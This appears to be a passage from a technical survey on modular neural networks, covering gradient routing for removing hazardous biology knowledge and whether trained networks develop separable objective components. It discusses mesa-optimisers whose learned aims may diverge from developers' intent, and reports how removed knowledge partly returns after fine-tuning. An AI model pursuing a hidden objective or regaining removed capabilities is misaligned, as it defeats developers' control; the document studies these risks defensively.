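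These arrangements would look alike if one kept only the biology experts, but they affect editing differently. A developer can repair arithmetic for every subject at once if it is in one place, but if each subject has its own copy, repairing one leaves the others faulty. To find out which arrangement a model has, one could identify the experts that matter for arithmetic in physics problems, delete them, and test arithmetic in chemistry problems.

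Deleting Monet's chemistry experts reduced accuracy on biology by 2.4 points, which suggests some sharing between the two subjects. But chemistry and biology also share facts, so the drop doesn't show that they share a computation. The recurrent networks described earlier give clearer evidence of shared computation, because their clusters of neurons corresponded to steps that several tasks had in common rather than to whole tasks. If a module for a computation should correspond to such a step, an expert for prepositions might be closer to one than an expert for biology is, but testing this would require ablating the preposition expert.

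Routing also separates only part of the computation. EMO, Monet and FlexOlmo divide the feed-forward layers, but inputs on every subject pass through the same attention layers. Rossigneux and Haroun divided at most three layers of their classifiers and say this is not enough to claim that the whole network's computation is modular.

Which kind of module is better depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to keep dangerous biology out of a public model needs a module for that subject, and the number of computations in it hardly matters. Someone who wants to understand or correct how a model reasons needs modules for computations. Dividing the experts by subject may make those computations harder to find by spreading copies of them over many groups.

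## Controlling which data update which parameters

When a router sends a token to an expert, only that expert runs and learns from the token. Gradient routing restricts only the learning. The whole network processes every example, but a mask that depends on the example determines which parameters learn from it. For example, a developer could let texts about viruses update only a reserved group of neurons, then delete those neurons after training.

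### Masking the gradient

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In its simplest form, the update for part j of the network on example i is

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η · mᵢⱼ · ∂Lᵢ/∂θⱼ,

where θⱼ stands for the part's parameters, η for the step size, Lᵢ for the loss on the example and mᵢⱼ for the mask. A mask of 1 gives ordinary gradient descent. With a mask of 0, the part learns nothing from the example.

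Cloud and colleagues apply the mask to activations. They replace an activation h with

m·h + (1 − m)·stop(h),

where stop(h) has the same value as h but counts as a constant when the computer calculates gradients. The two terms always add up to h, so the network's output doesn't change, but the gradient that flows back through h is multiplied by m.

Suppose a network has two blocks, A and B. Each multiplies the input by one weight, and the network adds the results. B is reserved for virology. Both weights start at 0, the step size is 0.25, and the loss is the squared error. The network trains on two virology texts, each with an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, but only one is labeled as virology.

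| Text | Output before | Slope for each weight | Mask for A and B | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 0 | −2 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unlabelled | 0.5 | −1 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The network now gives the right output, and deleting B reduces the output to 0.25. If the developer had instead filtered the data, discarding the labelled text and training only A on the rest, A would have reached 0.5. A trains on the unlabelled text under both methods, but it learns less from that text under gradient routing because B has already reduced the error.

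### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues first tested the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They used it to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the gradients for digits 0 to 4 through one half of these numbers and the gradients for 5 to 9 through the other half, and penalised large values. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but its output for 0 to 4 was nearly constant. An ordinary autoencoder trained on only one set of digits can also reconstruct the other set well, so this failure on 0 to 4 reflects a real separation.

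Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing in a language model with 28 million parameters. They routed the updates from words in children's stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, then deleted those neurons after training. When some of the forest stories were unlabelled, this removed the topic more thoroughly than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When all the forest stories were labelled, filtering made the topic hardest to relearn through retraining. In that case, after correction for the worse performance on other stories, gradient routing did about as well as RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on chosen texts.

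In the paper's largest model, which had 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The effect became selective for biology only after they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text. Even when they then retrained it on two of the biology texts, its loss remained 0.18 higher on biology and only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the result, so the routing had affected more than those words.

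### Reserving parameters in every layer

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In each block of a transformer, they reserve one of 32 attention heads and 64 neurons of the feed-forward layer, which has 2,048 or 4,096 neurons depending on the model. Training treats three groups of text differently:

| Text | What runs | What learns |
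|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Everything | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled as other subjects | Everything except the reserved part | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | Everything | Everything |

The method in the second row differs from pure gradient routing because it changes the forward pass. It trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part.

The new method also masks the gradients of parameters instead of the gradients of activations. Masking the gradient of a neuron's activation stops any gradient from passing back through that neuron to earlier layers, so the reserved parameters there also learn less. The neuron's outgoing weights still learn from the text, because their gradients depend only on the neuron's activation and the error that comes after it. Shilov and colleagues avoid both problems by calculating all gradients as usual and then setting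 those of the unreserved parameters to zero.

### Removing Spanish and removing biology

In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving 1 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled. They then deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish. This left the model almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any, and worse at it than a model trained on data from a filter that missed the same 1 per cent. However, its English was only as good as the filtered model's had been 80 per cent of the way through training.

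The second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. An automatic classifier labelled 3.7 per cent of the text as biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which discarded only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A negative penalty means the ordinary model would have needed more.

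| Method | General knowledge | Related subjects | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% |
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% |

The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they spent the same amount of training on fewer subjects. Masking removed the most biology and preserved more of the related subjects than the strict filter, with a small penalty on general knowledge (the paper gives 5 per cent in one place and 6 per cent in another). Shilov and colleagues say masking offers a better trade-off than filtering, meaning that it removes more biology at any given loss on other text. A developer who cared mainly about general knowledge at the end of training would still prefer a filter.

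The removal also withstood retraining. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology and counted how many biology tokens it needed to match an ordinary model's loss. The model with masking and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and an ordinary model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. Masking's small advantage over weak filtering may not be real, because the model with masking was worse overall when retraining began. When the researchers compared it with an equally undertrained filtered model, the two ended up on the same curve.

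### Where unlabelled data go

Unlabelled text of the target kind tends to train the reserved part, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They propose that the labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved part, which then help to predict similar unlabelled text. This reduces the error, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly towards learning the same features. In the two-block example, four labelled texts would raise B's weight to about 0.94. The next unlabelled text would raise A's weight by only 0.03, compared with 0.5 under filtering.

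If each block has two weights, one after the other, the reserved part may also receive a larger share of the gradient, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight in its block. Suppose both of A's weights are 0.1 and both of B's are 0.7. The output is 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.5, and the gradient for each of B's weights is seven times the gradient for each of A's.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled Spanish still reached the rest of the network. They trained ordinary models on all the English text and varying amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as their own model after deletion. In one run, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens had the same effect as 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, a leakage of about 0.7 per cent. Under filtering, leakage is 100 per cent by definition. Leakage was lower in larger models, and in the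 largest bilingual model it stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent as long as no more than 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. But these models had only 8 to 64 million parameters, and Spanish is an easy case because many of its words never occur in English.

Shilov and colleagues also examined the gradients with all masks switched off. Relative to the size of the parameters, Spanish text mostly updated the reserved part, as absorption predicts. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size can't fully explain the low leakage. They suspect that the gradients' direction matters too. The model had also been trained with complete labels, so the test shows what happens once a part has specialised, but not how many labels specialisation requires.

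Absorption can fail for several reasons:

- The reserved part has to run on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested a design in which stories without a label went only to the general expert. That expert learned about forests from them, and deleting the forest expert removed nothing unless every forest story had a label.
- Labelled examples have to shape the reserved part before the rest of the network learns the subject. In the two-block example, if the unlabelled text comes first, A's weight rises to 0.5.
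- A wrong label is worse than a missing one. If a biology text is labelled as history, selective gradient masking switches the reserved part off, and only the rest of the network can learn from it.
- The unlabelled texts have to resemble the labelled ones. Most of these experiments removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier might miss one kind of dangerous text entirely. Roland and colleagues, whose work on larger models comes next, list such errors as an open question.

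### Larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds one small module per subject to every feed-forward layer. On virology text, the general network and the virology module both run. Every batch of this text updates the module, but only some batches also update the general network. The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules on and off let this model approximate five models trained on differently filtered data, using the training compute of one.

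A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and then adds one LoRA adapter per subject, did nearly as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when several modules were on together, which made the LoRA version worse, and when half of the training data had no labels. With half the labels missing, GRAM without its modules performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for both filtering and LoRA. Absorption would explain this difference, but Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly.

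The researchers also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects, though larger models still did better on those subjects than smaller ones. The researchers did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on the research, says it has not applied GRAM to its production models and may never do so.

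All of these methods have to be in place while the model first learns a subject. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move knowledge within already trained mixture-of-experts models of roughly 26 to 35 billion parameters. In each layer, they copied the eight experts that hazardous texts used more than ordinary texts did. Hazardous texts then updated only the copies, while ordinary texts updated only the original experts and could not use the copies.

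Masking alone left much of the knowledge in place. One model, Intern-S2, originally answered 83.4 per cent of questions on hazardous biology correctly, where guessing gives 25 per cent. After it was trained with the gradient mask and the new experts were deleted, it still answered 68.4 per cent correctly. Blocking the copies on ordinary text and steering the router reduced this to 64.3 per cent. A gradient mask controls where new learning goes but does not erase what the original experts and attention layers already contain, so Jin and colleagues then applied RMU, which lowered the score to 29.6 per cent.

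The new experts were more useful during later training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of another model, Qwen3.5, on ordinary instructions that contained no life science. The table shows each version's accuracy on the same biology questions.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
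| New experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| New experts reattached for fine-tuning, then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the new experts seem to have absorbed much of what would otherwise have returned. But someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. That person's situation is closer to the third row, where the score rose by about 31 points without any attempt to teach the model biology.

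### Naming the roles in advance

Gradient routing requires someone to specify each role before training and find data that belong to it. This is easy for a language and feasible for a subject, but much harder for arithmetic or planning, because texts of every kind involve them. Routed modules therefore usually correspond to subjects, as EMO's groups of experts do. However, Cloud and colleagues also separated two behaviours in a small reinforcement learning experiment.

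Knowledge that two roles share has no obvious place in the model. Suppose vaccine research and weapons development both require knowing how viruses enter cells. If the model learns this from labelled texts, deleting the reserved part also makes it worse at vaccine research. If it learns this from ordinary texts, it can still use the knowledge for weapons development after the deletion.

The first of these drawbacks appeared in the experiments. On Wikipedia, selective gradient masking had a compute penalty of 38 per cent on biology-related subjects but only 5 per cent on general knowledge. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the accuracy lost by Jin and colleagues' models.

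Shilov and colleagues tried letting both kinds of text update some of the weights. With full masking, the model had been poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85 per cent, presumably because so few parameters could learn from the labelled articles. Sharing some weights made it much better at biology and slightly better at other subjects, but the deletion then removed less biology for a given loss on other text.

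Separation can be useful even if nobody deletes the reserved part. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for between 0 and 100 per cent of the training steps, then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each. For the same increase in loss on biology, the most separated models had about a quarter of the damage to other subjects under two of the methods, and about three quarters under the third. Masking may have changed the models in other ways too, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six.

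In the same models, articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also moved away from the other subjects, though three to four times less than biology did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the reserved part absorbed the biology in these articles. If so, absorption makes up for missing labels but also extends the module beyond what the designer specified. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it, and claim only that gradient routing could reduce the damage.

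## Whether a separate component for objectives can emerge

Most of the modules described so far hold knowledge of a subject or perform one step of a computation. An objective component would be a part that determines what a system aims at, separable from what it knows and how it plans. Developers could study this component to learn the system's aim, and replace it to correct that aim. Engineers can build one deliberately, for example as a module that calculates costs, but some researchers think ordinary training could also produce one.

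### What would count as an objective component

To count as an objective component, a part of a network should pass a test with three conditions:

1. Researchers can locate the part.
2. Changing it redirects the system's behaviour to a new aim that the researchers chose.
3. The system stays competent, so it achieves the new aim about as well as it achieved the old one.

Without the third condition, almost any serious damage could count. For example, a chess program damaged so that it moves at random has stopped playing to win without gaining a new aim.

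The clearest case is a planner with an objective component U. It predicts the outcome M(p) of each plan p it considers and picks the plan with the highest score U(M(p)). Suppose a delivery robot has two plans. Plan A delivers three parcels and uses five units of energy, while plan B delivers two parcels and uses one unit. If U counts parcels, the robot picks A. If U is the number of parcels minus the energy used, A scores −2 and B scores 1, so the robot picks B. The robot predicts outcomes and searches for plans the same way in both cases.

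Three other things are easy to confuse with U:

- A learned value estimate predicts how well things will turn out from the current state, such as a chess program's probability of winning. It combines an aim with a lot of knowledge about how to achieve it, so a new aim would require relearning much of it.
- A representation of a target's location records where something is. Changing an address in the robot's memory sends it to a different house, but it still aims to deliver parcels.
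- A bundle of habits consists of rules such as "turn left at the red door". Together they may look like the pursuit of one aim, although no part of the system represents that aim.

### Why training might produce a planner

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish systems that have been optimised for an objective from systems that run an optimisation process themselves. Gradient descent optimises an image classifier for low error, but the classifier itself doesn't usually search for anything. A trained network could, however, run its own search, in which case they call the network a mesa-optimiser and the training procedure the base optimiser. The two may have different objectives, because training selects a network for its behaviour on the training data and doesn't directly set the objective of its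 internal search.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives compression as its main reason to expect mesa-optimisers. Some tasks require a very complicated set of responses, and the paper argues that training tends to favour simpler networks. A procedure that works out the right response can be much simpler than a list of all the responses. For example, 1,000 mazes with 100 possible destinations each require 100,000 routes from a fixed starting point. A network could store all the routes or contain one pathfinder that takes a maze and a destination as inputs.

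The example also shows why varied tasks matter. If the destination never changed, it could be built into the pathfinder. Training on many destinations favors a planner that can accept different ones. Modularly varying goals had a similar effect in simulated evolution.

This argument has two weak points. The first is its claim about simplicity. Gradient descent may favour functions that many different settings of the weights can produce, and it is unclear whether a search procedure with a simple objective is such a function. The second is that a single pass through a network has a fixed number of steps, which limits how much the network can search.

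A planner with exchangeable goals also needs something to supply the goal. That could be a single stored objective or a rule that derives a goal from the situation, such as "head for the food if it is close, and otherwise for the corner". Such a rule can be just as compact as a stored objective. If the network uses one, a developer who replaced the current goal might find that the network returned to an old goal as soon as its surroundings changed.

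### Retargeting the search

If training does produce a general planner, researchers might be able to make direct use of it. Wentworth, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept for whatever people want it to aim at, such as the user's intention.
2. Find its general search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

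The method requires the system to have concepts that people can recognise, and a search process that works for more than one goal. If both assumptions hold, it would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a network's learned objective differs from the one its developers intended. Developers would still have to choose a good target, and they would probably have to repeat the procedure during training, before a system with the wrong aim became too capable. Wentworth himself doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, for which a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

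In the discussion below the essay, one critic objects that a system may do most of its work in generating plans rather than choosing between them. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so the result depends mainly on which plans it considers. Suppose the delivery robot generates ten good plans for delivering parcels, and an engineer changes U to reward finding potholes. The robot will pick whichever of the ten delivery routes crosses the most potholes, which may be a very poor way to look for them.

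Wentworth replies that a system can also generate good plans with general methods. His example is A*, a standard search algorithm that explores first the points with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of reaching point n and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost. One way to get h is to solve an easier version of the problem. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the remaining distance is just the straight line to the destination. For a destination 6 squares across and 8 squares up, this is √(6² + 8²) = 10. If the destination moves to 3 across and 4 up, the same formula gives 5. The estimate depends on the maze being a flat space, not on any particular destination, so it still works after a change of goal.

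The critic replies that a system with only one goal during training would probably learn shortcuts specific to that goal, because they make the search faster. Wentworth thinks recursion would prevent this. A good planner splits a problem into subproblems and applies itself to each, so it has to handle many goals even if its final goal is always the same. Researchers would need to change only the "outermost call", the goal from which all the subgoals follow. The critic accepts that a trained network could work like this, but still expects real systems to depend more on knowledge of their training tasks and less on search.

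Another commenter makes a similar objection using the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle maximise something other than winning, such as the largest number of pawns a player ever has. (Players never gain pawns in chess, so a better example would be the number of pawns a player has left at the end.) But its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames are specific to winning. Researchers could easily change Stockfish's aim, but it would be much worse at the new one until it had learned new rules. It would pass the first two conditions of the test and fail the third.

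How much this matters depends on how much efficiency is lost. Defenders of the proposal argue that a system able to handle a wide range of new tasks must rely on fairly general methods, and that a retargeted system might be good enough even if less efficient. The Stockfish commenter expects the loss to be far more than a factor of ten, in which case specialised systems would outcompete retargeted ones. The loss depends on how the network works internally, so the argument can't be settled without examining trained networks.

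Wentworth also cites the variety of jobs people take on. A colleague of his had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set rules for an online forum, and ship books abroad by Christmas. This is good evidence that general problem-solving can serve many aims. But a person who accepts a new job usually keeps the same reasons for working, so the job is more like a subgoal than a new final aim. The new task a chatbot receives in each prompt is also more like a subgoal, so its ability to switch tasks doesn't show that it has a separate part that determines why it follows the prompt.

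### A failed attempt to isolate an objective

*Trying to isolate objectives* describes a direct attempt to find an objective in a network's weights. The author first trained a small network by reinforcement learning on reward A, until it presumably understood its environment well. The author then continued training it in the same environment on a different reward, B. If the network already understood the environment, the second stage should mainly have changed its objective.

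To test this, the author reversed the change. If w_A and w_B are the weights after the two stages, the new weights are

w* = w_A − (w_B − w_A).

The author hoped the resulting network would avoid reward B. The subtraction also damaged its abilities, so the author retrained it briefly on A, but it still showed no sign of avoiding B.

This attempt fails the first condition because it didn't isolate a part that held the objective. The second stage may have changed the network's habits and its knowledge of the environment as well as any objective. Reversing a change in weights also doesn't always reverse its effect. If an output depends on w², for example, moving w from 0 to 1 has the same effect as moving it from 0 to −1. So the experiment is only weak evidence that the network had no objective component. The author suggests training copies of the network on many different second rewards and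 averaging the changes, so that some of those unrelated to the objective cancel out.

### The maze-solving network

Another experiment had more success in redirecting a network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When it was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

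The network's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. In 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, a simple statistical model used three distances to predict which one the network would take. The model was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting the cheese. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even among mazes with the same walking distance. This looks more like a goal that depends on the situation than a single stored objective.

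Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. To check what these channels did, they replaced the channels' activations with activations from a different maze and looked at the network's most likely move at the point where the two routes separated. That move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

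They then tried to choose the network's destination by setting a single activation, out of 32,768 at that stage, to a large positive value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves on the direct path to a chosen square. In small mazes without cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1 per cent of the time (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013), compared with about 3 per cent at 0.695.

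Squares far from the route to the top right corner were especially hard to target. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues had not found.

The network therefore meets the first two conditions only in part. The researchers found only some of the channels that guide it to the cheese, and no part responsible for going to the corner. Their edits often redirected the network, but only to a different place. This is like changing an address in the delivery robot's memory, because the edited channels represent where the cheese is, not that cheese is the thing to reach. Where an edit worked, the network could still find its way through the maze, so it partly meets the third condition, though only for this weaker kind of redirection.

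Mazes may also be too easy to require a planner with an explicit objective. On the podcast AXRP, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso describes another maze-solving network that learned to fill in dead ends. It treats any open square with walls on three sides as a wall, and repeats this until only the path between the start and the destination remains. This finds the solution without scoring possible outcomes, but it works only for mazes without loops.

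### The Sokoban network

Sokoban is a harder game, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several researchers have studied a type of recurrent network that learns Sokoban by reinforcement learning, with no built-in search algorithm or model of the game. It has about 1.3 million parameters and solves more levels if it processes the starting position several times before it moves.

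*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a network plans. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Linear probes on its activations could predict which way it would later push a box off each square. The predicted pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes improved when the network had more time before its first move. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

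Bush and colleagues also changed the network's plans by adding the probes' directions to its activations. In levels with a short and a long solution, they did this to suppress the short route and suggest the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90 to 99 per cent of cases for the player's own route and in 56 to 81 per cent for a box's route. Random directions of similar size worked in no more than about a third of cases. The network could therefore still solve levels after its plan was changed, but its aim was still to put the boxes on the targets.

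Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of this type makes its plans. Its three layers have 96 channels in total, each of which is a grid in the same layout as the board. They found that 59 of these are path channels. A high activation at some square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will later go right. The network builds its plans as follows:

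1. Filters detect the boxes and targets and activate the path channels on the squares next to them.
2. Other filters extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two paths use the same square in different directions, they suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

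The filters in step 2 encode which square a box reaches after each push, so they contain part of a transition model (a model of how actions change the state of the game).

Several interventions support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. Editing the channels for box movement changed the network's next move as intended 86 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both paths stayed active. When they made the negative activations at a wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

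*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a talk on the work, also describes "sort of a value function" in the network. Targets produce positive activations and obstacles negative ones, both spread along the paths, and the network mostly follows the path with the highest activation. The network also has an output that predicts future reward, but this is used in training and doesn't choose the network's moves.

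The value-like activations don't capture everything the network learned to do. Training deducts 0.1 points for every move, so the network should favor short routes, and it usually does. But the activations don't weaken as a route gets longer. Short routes usually win because the network extends all paths at the same speed, so a short one reaches its target first. To confirm this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly completed routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when each was missing two squares, but the shorter one when the longer route was missing three and the shorter still two.

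The preference for short routes is therefore a side effect of how the planner works. No part of the planner represents it, so nobody could replace it without changing the planner. The aim of reaching targets is also distributed, since it depends on the filters that start paths at targets, the filters that stop paths there, and how activations spread between them.

The network meets the first condition for its plans and much of its planning procedure, but not for an objective. Researchers can redirect its moves and its routes, but this doesn't change what counts as success. Editing the channels that mark targets could probably send boxes to other squares, but like the edits to the maze network, this would only change where the targets seem to be. A better test would be to make the network push boxes into corners or keep them away from targets, and check that it still planned well.

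Conversely, one experiment improved the network's competence without changing its aim. The network had trained on small boards, and on larger ones its plans faded before they reached the targets. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend plans by 1.2 allowed it to solve a kind of zigzag level on boards up to 25 squares wide instead of 15, although larger increases can make the plans chaotic.

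Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. That is reasonable if a mesa-optimiser is a network that compares possible plans and chooses between them. But such a network doesn't necessarily have an objective component, and the Sokoban network seems to plan without one. Garriga-Alonso, who worked on both Sokoban studies, says on AXRP that he had expected planning to involve scoring each possible future and picking the best. He had come to doubt that a system needs to evaluate a goal explicitly to act on it. He also thinks most trained networks probably have several drives, but that the Sokoban training selected strongly for one.

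This is limited evidence against the argument that training on many tasks produces exchangeable goals, because Sokoban has only one goal and the network never had to accept a new one. A commenter on *Trying to isolate objectives* suggests training a network on a game that requires search, such as chess, with varying rules. If the network developed a separate component for the current goal, researchers could try to set it to a goal that never occurred in training.

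### Value neurons in language models

Language models are a better place to look for a separate component for objectives than game-playing networks, because they have learned from far more varied tasks. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that a small number of neurons predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the activations passed from one layer to the next. They define the value of a partial answer as the probability that the model will reach the correct result if it continues from there.

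They trained a small network, the probe, to estimate this value from a layer's activations. Then they removed the probe's input coordinates in groups, starting with those that had the smallest weights. Its predictions hardly got worse when it used less than 1 per cent of the coordinates. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons. Other coordinates, which they call dopamine neurons after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards, track changes in the value. For example, if a reasoning step raises the probability of success from 0.4 to 0.9, the change is +0.5.

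To test whether the model uses the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of them to zero in one layer at a time. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, where it normally scores 75.2 per cent. The last column uses Wanda, a standard method for finding the important parts of a network.

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons chosen by Wanda removed |
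|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also harmed performance on some tasks more than others. Accuracy fell by 38 and 40 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems and by 16 points on science questions. On two tests of factual recall, it rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 points on the other.

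Xu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, and removing those could damage a model whatever they represent. A different probe might also select different neurons. The contrast with factual recall is weak evidence against general damage, but a long calculation might suffer more than a short factual answer from any kind of damage, because small errors have more chances to accumulate.

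Even if the neurons do represent value, they are not necessarily an objective component. An estimate of whether an answer will be right could just be an estimate of how hard the question is. A student may expect to fail an exam, but changing that expectation wouldn't change what the student is trying to achieve. The model could also have learned to track its chances of success because this helps it decide when to check its work.

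Ablation can't settle the question. The delivery robot would also be useless without U, because it couldn't choose between plans, but removing its map would make it useless too. The value neurons may meet the first condition, if they help set the model's aim, but these experiments don't test the second or third. To test those, researchers could edit the neurons so that they signal success for a different kind of answer, such as a wrong but convincing one. If the model then produced such answers as skilfully as it had solved the original problems, the neurons would be a strong candidate for an objective component.

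## Designing a separate component for objectives

Researchers can design a system so that one known part holds the objective, instead of searching a trained network for such a part. This meets the first condition of the three-part test by construction. The other two conditions, that the system takes on a new aim and remains as competent as before, are harder to guarantee because training can store parts of the old objective elsewhere in the system.

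### Successor features

In reinforcement learning, an agent often learns the value Q of each action. This is the total reward it can expect if it takes the action and then follows its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. Q mixes up what an action leads to with how much those results are worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. They describe each step with a list of features φ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = φᵀw. Since the weights w are the same at every step, they can come out of the sum over future steps:

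Q = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]ᵀw = ψᵀw.

Here E is the expected value, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The vector ψ contains the action's successor features, which are the expected total of each feature.

Suppose a robot's two features count the parcels and the pieces of litter it collects. Action A has ψ = (2, 0) and action B has ψ = (1, 3).

| Action | Value if w = (1, 0) | Value if w = (0, 1) |
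|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

The robot chooses A when w = (1, 0), because only parcels count, and B when w = (0, 1), because only litter counts. The vector w therefore holds the objective, and replacing the objective means changing two numbers. If nobody supplies the new weights, the agent can estimate them from the rewards it observes by ordinary regression, which is much easier than relearning Q.

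However, ψ predicts what will happen if the agent keeps following a particular policy, and the agent learned that policy under the old objective. Suppose the robot is at a junction. Going left leads to a room where it can take either one parcel or four pieces of litter, but not both, and going right leads to one piece of litter. The robot learned to take the parcel in the left room when only parcels counted, so (ignoring γ) ψ is (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right. If w changes to (0, 1), left is worth 0 and right is worth 1. Although the new w is correct, the robot goes right and collects one piece of litter instead of four, because ψ is still based on taking the parcel in the left room.

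The weighted sum also limits which objectives w can express. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) points out that a preference for a particular value of a feature can produce large errors. If the feature is a room's temperature, a weight can favour warmer or colder rooms, but not rooms at 20 degrees. A designer could add a feature for closeness to 20 degrees, but would have to think of it before the agent learned ψ.

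### A world model with a separate cost

The position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how actions would change it. A cost module rates each state with a single number, and an actor looks for actions that lead to a low cost. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator.

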